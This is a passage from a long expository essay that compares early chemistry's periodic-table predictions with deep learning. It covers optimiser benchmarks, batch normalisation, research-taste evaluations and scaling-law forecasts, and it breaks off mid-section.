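| Element | Property | Predicted in 1871 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium (gallium) | Atomic weight | 68 | 69.7 |
| | Density | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Eka-silicon (germanium) | Atomic weight | 72 | 72.6 |
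| | Density | 5.5 | 5.3 |

At first, gallium seemed to contradict the prediction. Its discoverer, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, initially measured a density of about 4.7, roughly 20% below the modern value. Mendeleev, who had never seen gallium, objected and stood by his own figure. According to a biography quoted by the bookseller Biblio, Lecoq de Boisbaudran did not accept Mendeleev's interpretation of the new metal, but he measured it again. In *About a New Metal, Gallium* (1877), he reported that a larger piece of pure metal gave 5.90 and 5.97, and he accepted that this confirmed the prediction.

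But the prediction had not helped anyone find the metal. Lecoq de Boisbaudran had never read Mendeleev's description, and thought this had probably helped him. Going by the predicted chemistry, he would have searched the solid that forms when ammonia is added to the dissolved ore, but small amounts of gallium stay in the liquid. He had been looking for new elements for fifteen years, guided partly by his own classification. About 435 kilograms of raw material yielded 0.65 grams of gallium. He also found it hard to reconcile the theory with gallium's melting point of about 30 °C, which is low enough for it to melt in a warm hand. Marshall and Marshall, in *Paul Emile (Francois) Lecoq de Boisbaudran 1838-1912*, describe him as polite but forceful in crediting his own technique, which identified elements by the light they give off. Mendeleev later claimed to have discovered gallium himself,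 according to the Linda Hall Library's *Paul Emile Lecoq de Boisbaudran*.

Chemists also used the table to correct what they thought they knew about familiar elements. Beryllium oxide contains 16 grams of oxygen for every 9 grams of beryllium. If the oxide has one atom of each element, beryllium has an atomic weight of 9. Many chemists thought it had two beryllium atoms for every three of oxygen, and in that case

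atomic weight = (3 × 16 × 9/16) ÷ 2 = 13.5

Chemists disagreed for years about whether beryllium's atomic weight was 9 or 13.5. At 13.5, it would have to go between carbon (12) and nitrogen (14) in the periodic table, where there was no gap and its neighbours did not resemble it. At 9, it would fit between lithium and boron. The dispute ended when two chemists who had supported 13.5 measured the density of beryllium chloride vapour. Its molecules should weigh about 80 if beryllium's atomic weight was 9 and about 120 if it was 13.5, and the density supported 80.

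Historians disagree about how much the new elements did to persuade chemists. Stewart credits the detailed predictions with putting Mendeleev ahead of rivals such as Lothar Meyer, who had published a similar system. Scerri and Worrall argue that the table's success in organising known facts counted just as much. They emphasise argon, a gas nobody had predicted, which chemists later fitted into the table by adding a column. Their view fits the Royal Society's decision to award the 1882 Davy Medal to both Mendeleev and Meyer.

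One argument for giving predictions more weight as evidence is that a theorist can adjust a theory to fit known facts, but not a measurement that nobody has made. Scerri and Worrall reply that experts can often tell when a theory has been forced to fit. A forced fit is easier to detect in chemistry, where an element has to suit its place in the periodic table in several independent ways, than in a field where almost any result has a plausible explanation.

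### Where the table failed

Mendeleev also predicted elements that do not exist. Eric Scerri, a historian and philosopher of chemistry, counts eight successful predictions and seven failures, according to Stewart. Five of the failures came from one part of the table, where Mendeleev had no proper place for the lanthanides, a run of very similar metals that interrupts the usual pattern. His layout left blanks there, and he expected relatives of niobium, iodine and other elements to fill them. The other two failures were supposed elements lighter than hydrogen, one of which he thought was the ether that physicists believed carried light.

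Stewart counts the five failed predictions as a single mistake and dismisses the last two because Mendeleev did not derive them from the properties of known elements. That is a fair judgement of Mendeleev as a chemist, but someone who relied on the table in 1871 to decide where to look for new elements would have gone wrong five times, with no warning that this region of the table was different.

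Mendeleev's prediction for tellurium was wrong. In 1869 he wrote that its atomic weight had to be between 123 and 126 and could not be 128, because tellurium comes before iodine, which has a weight of 127. The chemist Bohuslav Brauner then measured about 125, and Mendeleev presented this as a success in his 1889 lecture. The true value is 127.6, so the older measurement was right and both the prediction and Brauner's measurement were wrong. For gallium, the theory had been right and the first measurement wrong, and chemists at the time had no general way to tell which was at fault when the two disagreed. Even the match Mendeleev was proudest of was partly luck. He predicted a density of 4.7 for germanium oxide and the measured value was 4.703, but the modern value for its common form is about 4.2.

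Mendeleev had put tellurium in the right place for the wrong reason. Henry Moseley showed in 1913 that an element's position depends on the positive charge of its nucleus, which usually, but not always, rises with atomic weight. Mendeleev could not have known this, and he admitted he did not understand why the periodic law held. Of the earlier claims about AI, (b) was true of chemistry in 1871 and (c) was already becoming false. Chemists had a general law that worked before they could explain it, but they could not understand where the pattern would break until physicists worked out how electrons are arranged in atoms.

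It is still not entirely certain how far an element's column in the periodic table predicts its behavior. Stewart mentions studies in which flerovium, a very heavy artificial element in the same column as lead, seemed to behave more like a noble gas such as argon. He warns that chemists may be repeating Mendeleev's mistake by trusting the columns too far.

### Four tests for any field

Alchemy became chemistry gradually. Chemists could calculate combining weights by about 1810, agreed on atomic weights in the 1860s, found the first predicted element in 1875 and understood the exceptions only in the twentieth century. Each achievement suggests a test for other fields, and a field may pass some of these tests long before the rest.

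One test is whether researchers share quantities that they can measure and compare. The chemists of 1850 had excellent balances, yet one book might give calcium an atomic weight of 20 and another 40. Deep learning partly meets this test, since anyone with access to a model can count its parameters and calculate its loss exactly. But if two models divide text into different symbols, researchers must convert their losses to a common unit before comparing them directly. Researchers also have no agreed unit for how capable a model is.

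Chemistry also had rules for combining parts. From a chemical formula, a student can calculate how much of each ingredient a reaction needs. An engineer who adds a layer to a network can calculate how many parameters it adds, but usually not how much it will help. Alchemists could describe what happened in the flask but knew nothing of atoms. Gavranović points out that deep learning differs from alchemy because researchers completely understand its lowest level, the individual mathematical operations. He thinks they lack good building blocks at the scale between single operations and whole networks.

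A field should also make correct predictions about cases nobody has seen, and make them precise enough that they could be shown to be wrong. Mendeleev predicted that an undiscovered metal would have a density of 6.0, which a measurement could have contradicted. He would have earned little credit for saying only that there was probably another metal. Nguyen observes that in deep learning several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing it. Such explanations may be true, but they have not been tested against unseen cases as Mendeleev's prediction was.

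The hardest test is whether people know where their laws apply. Proust's law applies to water but not to brass, and chemists learned to tell which substances it covers. Nguyen reports that nobody has a reliable general way to tell when an input is too different from the training data for a neural network to handle. A network that works well on thousands of test images may fail on another that has been altered too slightly for a person to see.

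### Medicine, neuroscience and cookery

Chemistry may be too high a standard for deep learning. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but researchers still debate exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Nguyen points out that nobody calls medicine alchemy, and the same is true of neuroscience.

He attributes the difference to the fact that researchers cannot neatly divide a network's behaviour into levels and that its learned features are hard to interpret. A molecule has a formula and an electron has a mass, but a network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers. He does not attribute the difference to complexity, since brains and large collections of molecules are complex too.

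These reasons distinguish deep learning from chemistry more clearly than from neuroscience. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether to explain behaviour through single cells, circuits or whole regions of the brain, and many brain cells respond to combinations of things that have no simple name. Neuroscientists are worse off in one way, because they cannot record every cell in a living human brain, while AI researchers can read every number in a network.

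Nguyen also observes, perhaps more importantly, that people can explain and often predict one another's behaviour from beliefs and desires without knowing anything about neurons, but have no equally dependable shorthand for neural networks. Medicine has a different advantage in its long experience with the same kind of patient. A drug that passed a careful trial thirty years ago will usually still work, because human bodies have hardly changed. But a developer may replace an AI model within months, and the tests of the old model may not apply to the new one.

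In a 2023 online argument about whether AI was still a science, one participant compared machine learning with ancient cookery and medicine, but more specifically with those crafts shortly after a society had lost its traditions and had to start again, with a few recent rules of thumb in place of centuries of experience. Others objected that a field can be scientific even if its subject is messy, and that any definition broad enough to include chemistry should include AI. The reply was that researchers could not reliably predict or explain what a particular system does, even by messy methods, and that this was the problem, not messiness.

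The cookery comparison is fairer than it may sound, because cooks can predict a great deal. A cook who knows nothing about proteins can say how long an egg needs to boil and be right nearly every time. But the cook learned that time under particular conditions. At 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90 °C, and the usual time leaves the egg underdone. The cook can find a new time by trial and error, but someone who knows how air pressure affects boiling could have warned the cook in advance.

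## Can researchers tell in advance which method will work?

Researchers who invent a new kind of layer or a new way of adjusting parameters would like to know whether it will help before they start an expensive training run. Claim (c) is that no general law would let them work this out. Rahimi supported the claim in his 2017 speech with technical examples, two of which are simple enough to follow by hand.

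### A stalled network and a change in rounding

Rahimi trained a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps to copy a fixed linear rule. A perfect solution existed, but gradient descent lowered the loss quickly at first and then almost stopped, far from that solution. Levenberg–Marquardt, an older method that also uses the curvature of the loss, solved the problem in a few steps. Rahimi suggested that people often blame themselves when a network fails to train, although the training method may be at fault.

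A loss with two parameters can stall in the same way. Suppose the loss is *x*² + 0.0001*y*², and both parameters start at 1. As with *x*² alone, the learning rate has to stay below 1, and a rate of 0.5 takes *x* to 0 in one step, which cuts the loss from 1.0001 to about 0.0001. But *y* shrinks by only a ten-thousandth of its value at each step, so it needs about 6,900 steps to halve. On a graph, the loss would seem to have reached its minimum while *y* had hardly moved.

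Textbooks on optimisation have explained such stalls for decades, so the example is weak evidence that nobody understands gradient descent. Xu, Min and colleagues studied this kind of network in *Linear Convergence of Gradient Descent for Finite Width Over-parametrized Linear Networks* and showed that each training step shrinks the loss by at least a fixed percentage, though a very small percentage would still look like a stall. Levenberg–Marquardt is also not a practical remedy for large networks. In its basic form, it needs a table with a row and a column for every parameter, or 9 billion billion entries for a model with 3 billion parameters. Rahimi's example is more persuasive as an illustration of how hard it is to diagnose a stall. When a real network stops improving, its designers often can't tell whether to change the network, the data or the optimisation method.

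In the other example, a colleague emailed Rahimi to say that someone on another team had changed how the software rounded numbers, and that a network that had trained well now failed almost completely.

Suppose, for example, that the software keeps two decimal places, a parameter stands at 1.00, and a training step would move it up or down by 0.004. If the software rounds to the nearest value, both 1.004 and 0.996 become 1.00, and the change is lost. If it cuts off the extra digits instead, 1.004 becomes 1.00 but 0.996 becomes 0.99. Upward changes are lost while downward changes grow to 0.01, so over thousands of steps the parameter drifts towards zero. Real software keeps more digits, but training also involves far more steps.

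This was arguably an ordinary software fault, and specialists know how to limit the error in a single rounded operation. But nobody could calculate how much rounding error this network would tolerate. The computer scientist Santosh Nagarakatte has retold the story in a talk about faulty mathematical software, and warned that developers who move a model from one company's GPU to another's may get quite different results. LeCun defended inventing first and explaining later, but his reply did not discuss either example.

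### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

Rahimi wrote after the speech that newcomers find the field mystifying because researchers talk about entire models rather than "small building blocks". Batch normalisation, the popular technique he had criticised on stage, is one such block, and researchers have since tested the original explanation of it.

Large networks usually train on a batch of examples at each step, not on one. Batch normalisation takes the values that one neuron produces across the batch and puts them on a standard scale:

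new value = γ × (old value − batch mean) ÷ batch standard deviation + β

If a neuron outputs 2, 4, 4 and 6 for four pictures, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the standardised values are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A neuron that outputs 200, 400, 400 and 600 has the same standardised values. Training then adjusts γ and β like any other parameters, so the scale can still change if that lowers the loss.

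Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation in 2015 and used it to match the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps. They attributed the gain to reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which also change during training, so it has to keep adapting to inputs whose average and spread are shifting. They argued that batch normalisation keeps the average and spread steady.

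In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry of MIT reintroduced the instability that Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation removed. They trained an image classifier with batch normalisation and added random noise to the normalised values, changing the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and clearly better than the one without it. If Ioffe and Szegedy had been right, most of the benefit should have disappeared.

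The MIT group proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient changes less between nearby points and training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and a proof under simplifying assumptions. But this explanation can't be complete. Greg Yang and colleagues showed in 2019 that in very deep networks without shortcuts between layers, batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth, until the network cannot train.

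By then, engineers had used the technique successfully for three years with an explanation that was wrong or at least badly incomplete. The mistake would have mattered to someone who relied on the explanation to design something new, for instance by looking for better ways to hold each layer's inputs steady.

Noam Shazeer, then at Google, offered no explanation for the improvement he reported in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models. Shazeer changed one of its standard layers so that it computes two sets of numbers and multiplies them together, which lets one set turn the other up or down. He tried several versions, keeping the number of parameters and the amount of calculation the same, and the best lowered the loss from about 1.68 to about 1.63. He wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine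 benevolence". Meta's Llama models and many others now use one of these designs.

### How optimisers lost most of their advantage

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into adjustments. The usual choice for language models is AdamW. It divides each parameter's adjustment by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

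Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the parameters of a layer as a table, or matrix, rather than as separate numbers. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has a gradient with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). This gradient has a part of strength 10 that treats the two inputs alike and a part of strength 0.1 that separates them. On its first step, AdamW would change all four numbers by about the same amount, so its adjustment would lose the weaker part. Muon gives both parts roughly equal strength, so the rows of its adjustment are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1).

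Inventors of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten rivals on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on one to eight times a commonly recommended amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. They measured each rival's speedup by dividing the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss by the amount the rival had used.

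The researchers spent most of their effort on tuning. For each optimiser, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, then retuned only the most sensitive hyperparameters for six more. For the largest model, they calculated good settings from formulas fitted to the smaller ones.

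No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones all treat parameters as matrices, and their speedup fell from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Among models of that size trained on the most text, AdamW averaged 67.15% on a set of benchmarks and Muon 66.98%, so Muon's lower loss did not visibly improve what the model could do.

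Wen and colleagues also traced many of the larger claims to comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several inventors had run AdamW at settings copied from OpenAI's GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made it up to twice as fast on a small model. Giving both optimisers the same settings isn't fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser. Researchers also couldn't safely pick the winner early, because the loss curves sometimes crossed towards the end of training.

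Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that the advantage shrinks with size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they used theory to adjust the settings as models grew, and Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the gain quickly vanished. They point out that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute, so slightly poor settings can wipe out a real gain. Wen and colleagues had checked their calculated settings at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search, but only for AdamW, so Muon may have been at a disadvantage there.

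### Muon and its successors in 2026

Some of the same researchers then tried to stop the decline, this time starting from a theory. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) first asked why weight decay, which shrinks a layer's weights, helps. Many layers sit next to a normalising step that removes scale, as batch normalisation does, so doubling all the weights in such a layer has no effect, and one would expect the same of shrinking them.

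Earlier theorists had suggested that the effect of an adjustment depends on the angle by which it turns a layer's weights. If the weights form an arrow of length 10, a sideways adjustment of length 1 turns it by about 6 degrees, but the same adjustment turns an arrow of length 20 by only about 3. Weight decay keeps the arrow short and so controls how fast it turns. Wen, Dang and colleagues fixed the lengths of both the arrow and the adjustment directly, a method they call Hyperball. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as much text as Muon with Hyperball to reach the same loss, but only about 1.1 times as much as ordinary Muon.

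The theory behind the method is rough because it treats gradients as pure random noise, but it led to a change that worked. The gain was less clear in a public contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible. Hyperball cut the steps AdamW needed from 5,625 to 4,875, but Muon took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball and ended with almost the same loss.

Another proposed improvement to Muon weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, compared it with ordinary Muon on very small models. When both versions used the same settings, the new one seemed to save a third of the compute, a speed-up of 1.52 times. After Xin tuned both, the speed-up fell to 1.03 times and the difference in loss shrank by about 90%. The remaining difference favoured the new version in all four repeated runs and grew with model size, although the largest model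 used only 15 million parameters at a time.

Xin had also registered three predictions in advance, each based on a different idea of how the new version works. The predicted quantity was the new version's best product of learning rate and weight decay, divided by ordinary Muon's. Under one common schedule for lowering the learning rate, the predicted ratios were 1, 1.36 and 10. The measured ratio was 1.41, which was too uncertain to distinguish between the first two. Under another schedule, the predictions were 1, 1.05 and 10, and the measured ratio was 0.29. All three ideas failed, and Xin left the result as an open question.

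Whether Muon beats AdamW depends on whether the two are given equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models and image classifiers with both. Given equal data, Muon reached a lower loss in all 20 pairs of runs. Given equal time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW won on language because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. Better software would speed up those calculations, so the result may not hold for large models. But *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in image generators with up to 15 billion parameters, where Muon's extra calculations cancelled some or all of its advantage per step.

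The ranking can also change after training. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower task. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon, once the original training had used enough data. In larger models this happened at a lower ratio of data to parameters. Developers have still used Muon to train some of the largest models. Moonshot used a variant for Kimi K2, and Microsoft used Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

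### What would count as a law

Nobody has a law for choosing optimisers. With such a law, someone could take a few facts about a planned run, such as the model's size, the amount of data and the time each step takes, and calculate which optimiser will perform best and by how much. They would also know when the calculation would fail.

Researchers do have formulas for tuning an optimiser they have already chosen. Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted one that gives the best value of a hyperparameter from the number of parameters *N* and the amount of data *D*:

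best value = α × *N*^(−A) × *D*^(−B) + β

They fitted α, β, A and B separately for each hyperparameter, using 12 combinations of model size and amount of data. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the calculated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found by searching. A similar method worked less well for Xin. A formula fitted to the two smallest models overshot the best setting for the third by 30–50%, which raised the loss by up to 0.002, nearly half the advantage Xin was trying to measure.

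One forecast of which method will work better is precise enough to test. From 16 runs, Wen, Hall and colleagues calculated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the recommended amount of text. The larger image generators do not test this forecast because they are a different kind of model. An 8-billion-parameter run in which Muon with Hyperball beat AdamW does not test it either, because the run used a modified Muon and the researchers chose the settings for both optimisers by hand.

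Most other advice is a rule of thumb. Designers normalise values between layers, use Shazeer's multiplied layers, and try a matrix-based optimiser when data limits them more than time does. They have good reason to expect each of these to help in a familiar kind of model, but they can't calculate how much it will help or where it will stop helping. So (c) is still largely true of choosing methods, although Hyperball shows that an incomplete theory can help researchers decide what to try.

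### Whether good judgement can replace a law

Experienced researchers have a sense of which experiments are worth running, often called research taste, and AI systems now have some of it too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this taste with eight research tasks, ranging from choosing training data to making models resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU.

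Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford provided the human results. At least two tried each task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best attempt. They then compared how much GPU time a model and that expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model would be rated 2.

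Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to match what the best expert did in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied between tasks. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. But these tasks had quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

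Opus 5.5 and the other models succeeded mostly by combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either, so people and models were alike in this respect, at least within 40 GPU hours. The best experts handled random variation better than the models did. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

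Other tests of taste measure what researchers prefer or pursue, which can differ from what works. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and recorded which of each pair experienced researchers favoured. It estimates that another researcher would agree with those choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but matched its specific approaches much less well. Nobody ran the unmatched proposals, so some of them might have worked.

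Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by giving models the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores, and asking for the new score. They did this for 1,173 experiments and measured each error relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models had an error of roughly 0.4, about halfway between the two. That is accurate enough to rule out some bad ideas without running them, but when two ideas would score similarly, researchers still have to run both, even with a model that predicts better than experts.

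## How accurately can the result of a training run be predicted?

Researchers can predict the final loss of a large training run far better than they can predict which new method will work. Once a team has chosen a recipe, it can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend the curve to a model that needs hundreds of times as much compute. Several recent forecasts of this kind were off by less than 1%. They are the best evidence against (c), the claim that no general law lets anyone work out results in advance.

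### From learning curves to scaling laws

Researchers noticed the pattern long before they used it to plan large models. In 2001 Banko and Brill trained a program to tell easily confused words apart and saw its error fall along a regular curve as they added data, according to *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling. In December 2017, the month of Rahimi's alchemy speech, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They found the same kind of curve, a power law, in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Under a power law, multiplying the data by a given factor always divides the error by the same amount. If ten times as much data halves the error, a hundred times as much quarters it. The team wrote that the exponents, which set the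 steepness of the curve, were "yet to be explained by theoretical work".

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended this to language models. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, and some trends held over a range of more than ten-million-fold. The network's width and depth made little difference. The fits implied that a team with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), and many later models used about the same amount of text.

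Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this against DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection and scored higher in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU.

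The first scaling laws were smooth and covered an enormous range, but the recommendations drawn from them led companies to build models several times too large for their compute. One cause was how Kaplan's team handled the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of a run to bring the loss down. The team planned every run for the same length and took the losses for smaller amounts of data from partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This made training on less data look worse than it was and distorted the comparison between model size and data. Other researchers later reproduced both sets of recommendations by changing a few such details, including which parameters they counted.

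### The formula, term by term

Hoffmann's team summarised its results in one formula:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*L* is the final loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants found by fitting the formula to finished runs. The 2022 paper gives *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It exists because text is not fully predictable. After "She was born in", even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over many places. The second term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text.

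For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, *N*^0.34 is about 1,148 and *D*^0.28 about 766, so

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ 1,148 + 410.7 ÷ 766 = 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58

At that loss, the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 13. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the same sum gives a loss of about 1.94, or a probability of about 1 in 7. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the larger run needs 4,900 times as much compute as the smaller one.

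The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. Halving the size term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Most of Chinchilla's predicted loss is the floor, which adding parameters or text cannot reduce.

### A second fit to the same runs

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) checked these coefficients against 240 of the runs, reconstructed from a chart in the 2022 paper. The position of each point gave the model's size and compute, and the colour gave its loss. The published formula fitted these runs poorly, for two reasons. The 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run. The fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as the 2022 team confirmed. This early stop made the reported margin of error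 so narrow that about 600,000 runs would have been needed to justify it.

The new fit has *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table compares it with the 2022 formula for the two models above. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Fit | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2022, as printed | 1.69 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
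| | 2022, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 2.53 |
| | 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 2022, as printed | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| | 2022, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |
| | 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The smaller model lies well inside the range of the original runs, where the unrounded 2022 fit and the refit agree to two decimal places. *B* is five times larger in one than in the other, but the refit's higher floor makes up for its smaller data term. No run came near the floor, so the data constrain the total much better than they constrain its parts.

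The two fits' predictions diverge outside that range. Chinchilla was over four times larger than any model in the fit, and the two predictions of its loss differ by 0.05. For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the unrounded 2022 fit predicts a loss of 1.79 and the refit predicts 1.88. The refit puts the lowest possible loss at 1.82, so if it is right, no model trained on this kind of text could reach 1.79.

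The two fits also imply different ratios of training data to model size. At Chinchilla's scale, the 2022 coefficients give about 70 tokens per parameter and the refit gives about 20. Hoffmann's team had used 20 because its other two methods, which did not rely on the formula, both supported that ratio, so the faulty fit did not change its main recommendation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recounted the models' parameters and found discrepancies that barely change the recommendation. For example, a standard formula for counting parameters gives 152 million for one model that the 2022 paper lists at 163 million.

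### Forecasts made before the result

Developers often need less than the full formula. If they always use the same number of tokens per parameter, compute alone determines both the size and the data, and they can fit a simpler curve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives one example:

*L* = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is compute, *b* is negative and *c* is the floor. OpenAI fitted this curve to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4, with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. On the published graph, GPT-4's final loss is almost exactly on the curve. But OpenAI gave no figure for the error and did not disclose the model's size or compute, so outsiders could not check the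 forecast.

Marin, an open research project, has since published a forecast that outsiders can check. It trained a family of models called Delphi with a single recipe and registered a prediction of the largest model's final loss before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss, and the runs used to make it had at least 300 times less compute than the largest model.

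An error of 0.2% would mean little if loss hardly changed over that range. By a rough estimate from Besiroglu's formula, the final 300-fold increase in compute would lower the loss from about 2.41 to 2.03 at 20 tokens per parameter. Predicting no change would therefore give an error of about 19%, roughly a hundred times Marin's.

The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), pointed out that such forecasts let teams propose training runs costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence in the result. They also help with debugging, because a loss well above the curve suggests something has gone wrong. The curve cannot predict the bug itself, and OpenAI's description covers only "properly-trained" models.

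### A small error in loss, a large one in compute

Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, it is easy to predict the loss for a given amount of compute but hard to predict the compute needed for a given loss. For Chinchilla, the unrounded 2022 fit gives a loss of 1.92 and the refit gives 1.97, a difference of less than 3%. But according to the refit, getting from 1.97 down to 1.92 takes about ten times as much compute. A company can therefore tolerate this disagreement when predicting the loss it will get for a fixed budget, but not when predicting the budget it needs for a loss of 1.92.

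*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) tested how much predictions from the same training runs can differ, using four real sets of runs, including Delphi. For each set, it searched for coefficients that fitted the runs at least as well as those from the usual fitting method, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. These are extremes, and part of the spread arose because the usual method had not found the best fit. Better software would not remove all of the spread, because in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

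The choice of formula also affects accuracy. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula describes the 2022 runs well when fitted to all of them, but is much less accurate when fitted to the low-compute runs and tested on runs with up to 50 times the compute. In *Meta Models* (2026), researchers fitted the same formula to 81 of the smaller Delphi runs and tested it on seven larger ones. The average error was 0.149, compared with 0.018 for Marin's forecast. A machine-learning method that learned to correct the formula reduced the average error to 0.009, although its error on the largest run was 0.032. Marin had the harder task, because it made its forecast before the result existed.

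One reason for these errors is that the formula simply adds the size term to the data term. It therefore assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on 404 runs that other researchers had published, and found that extra text helped larger models more. They proposed a formula with one more number, *k*:

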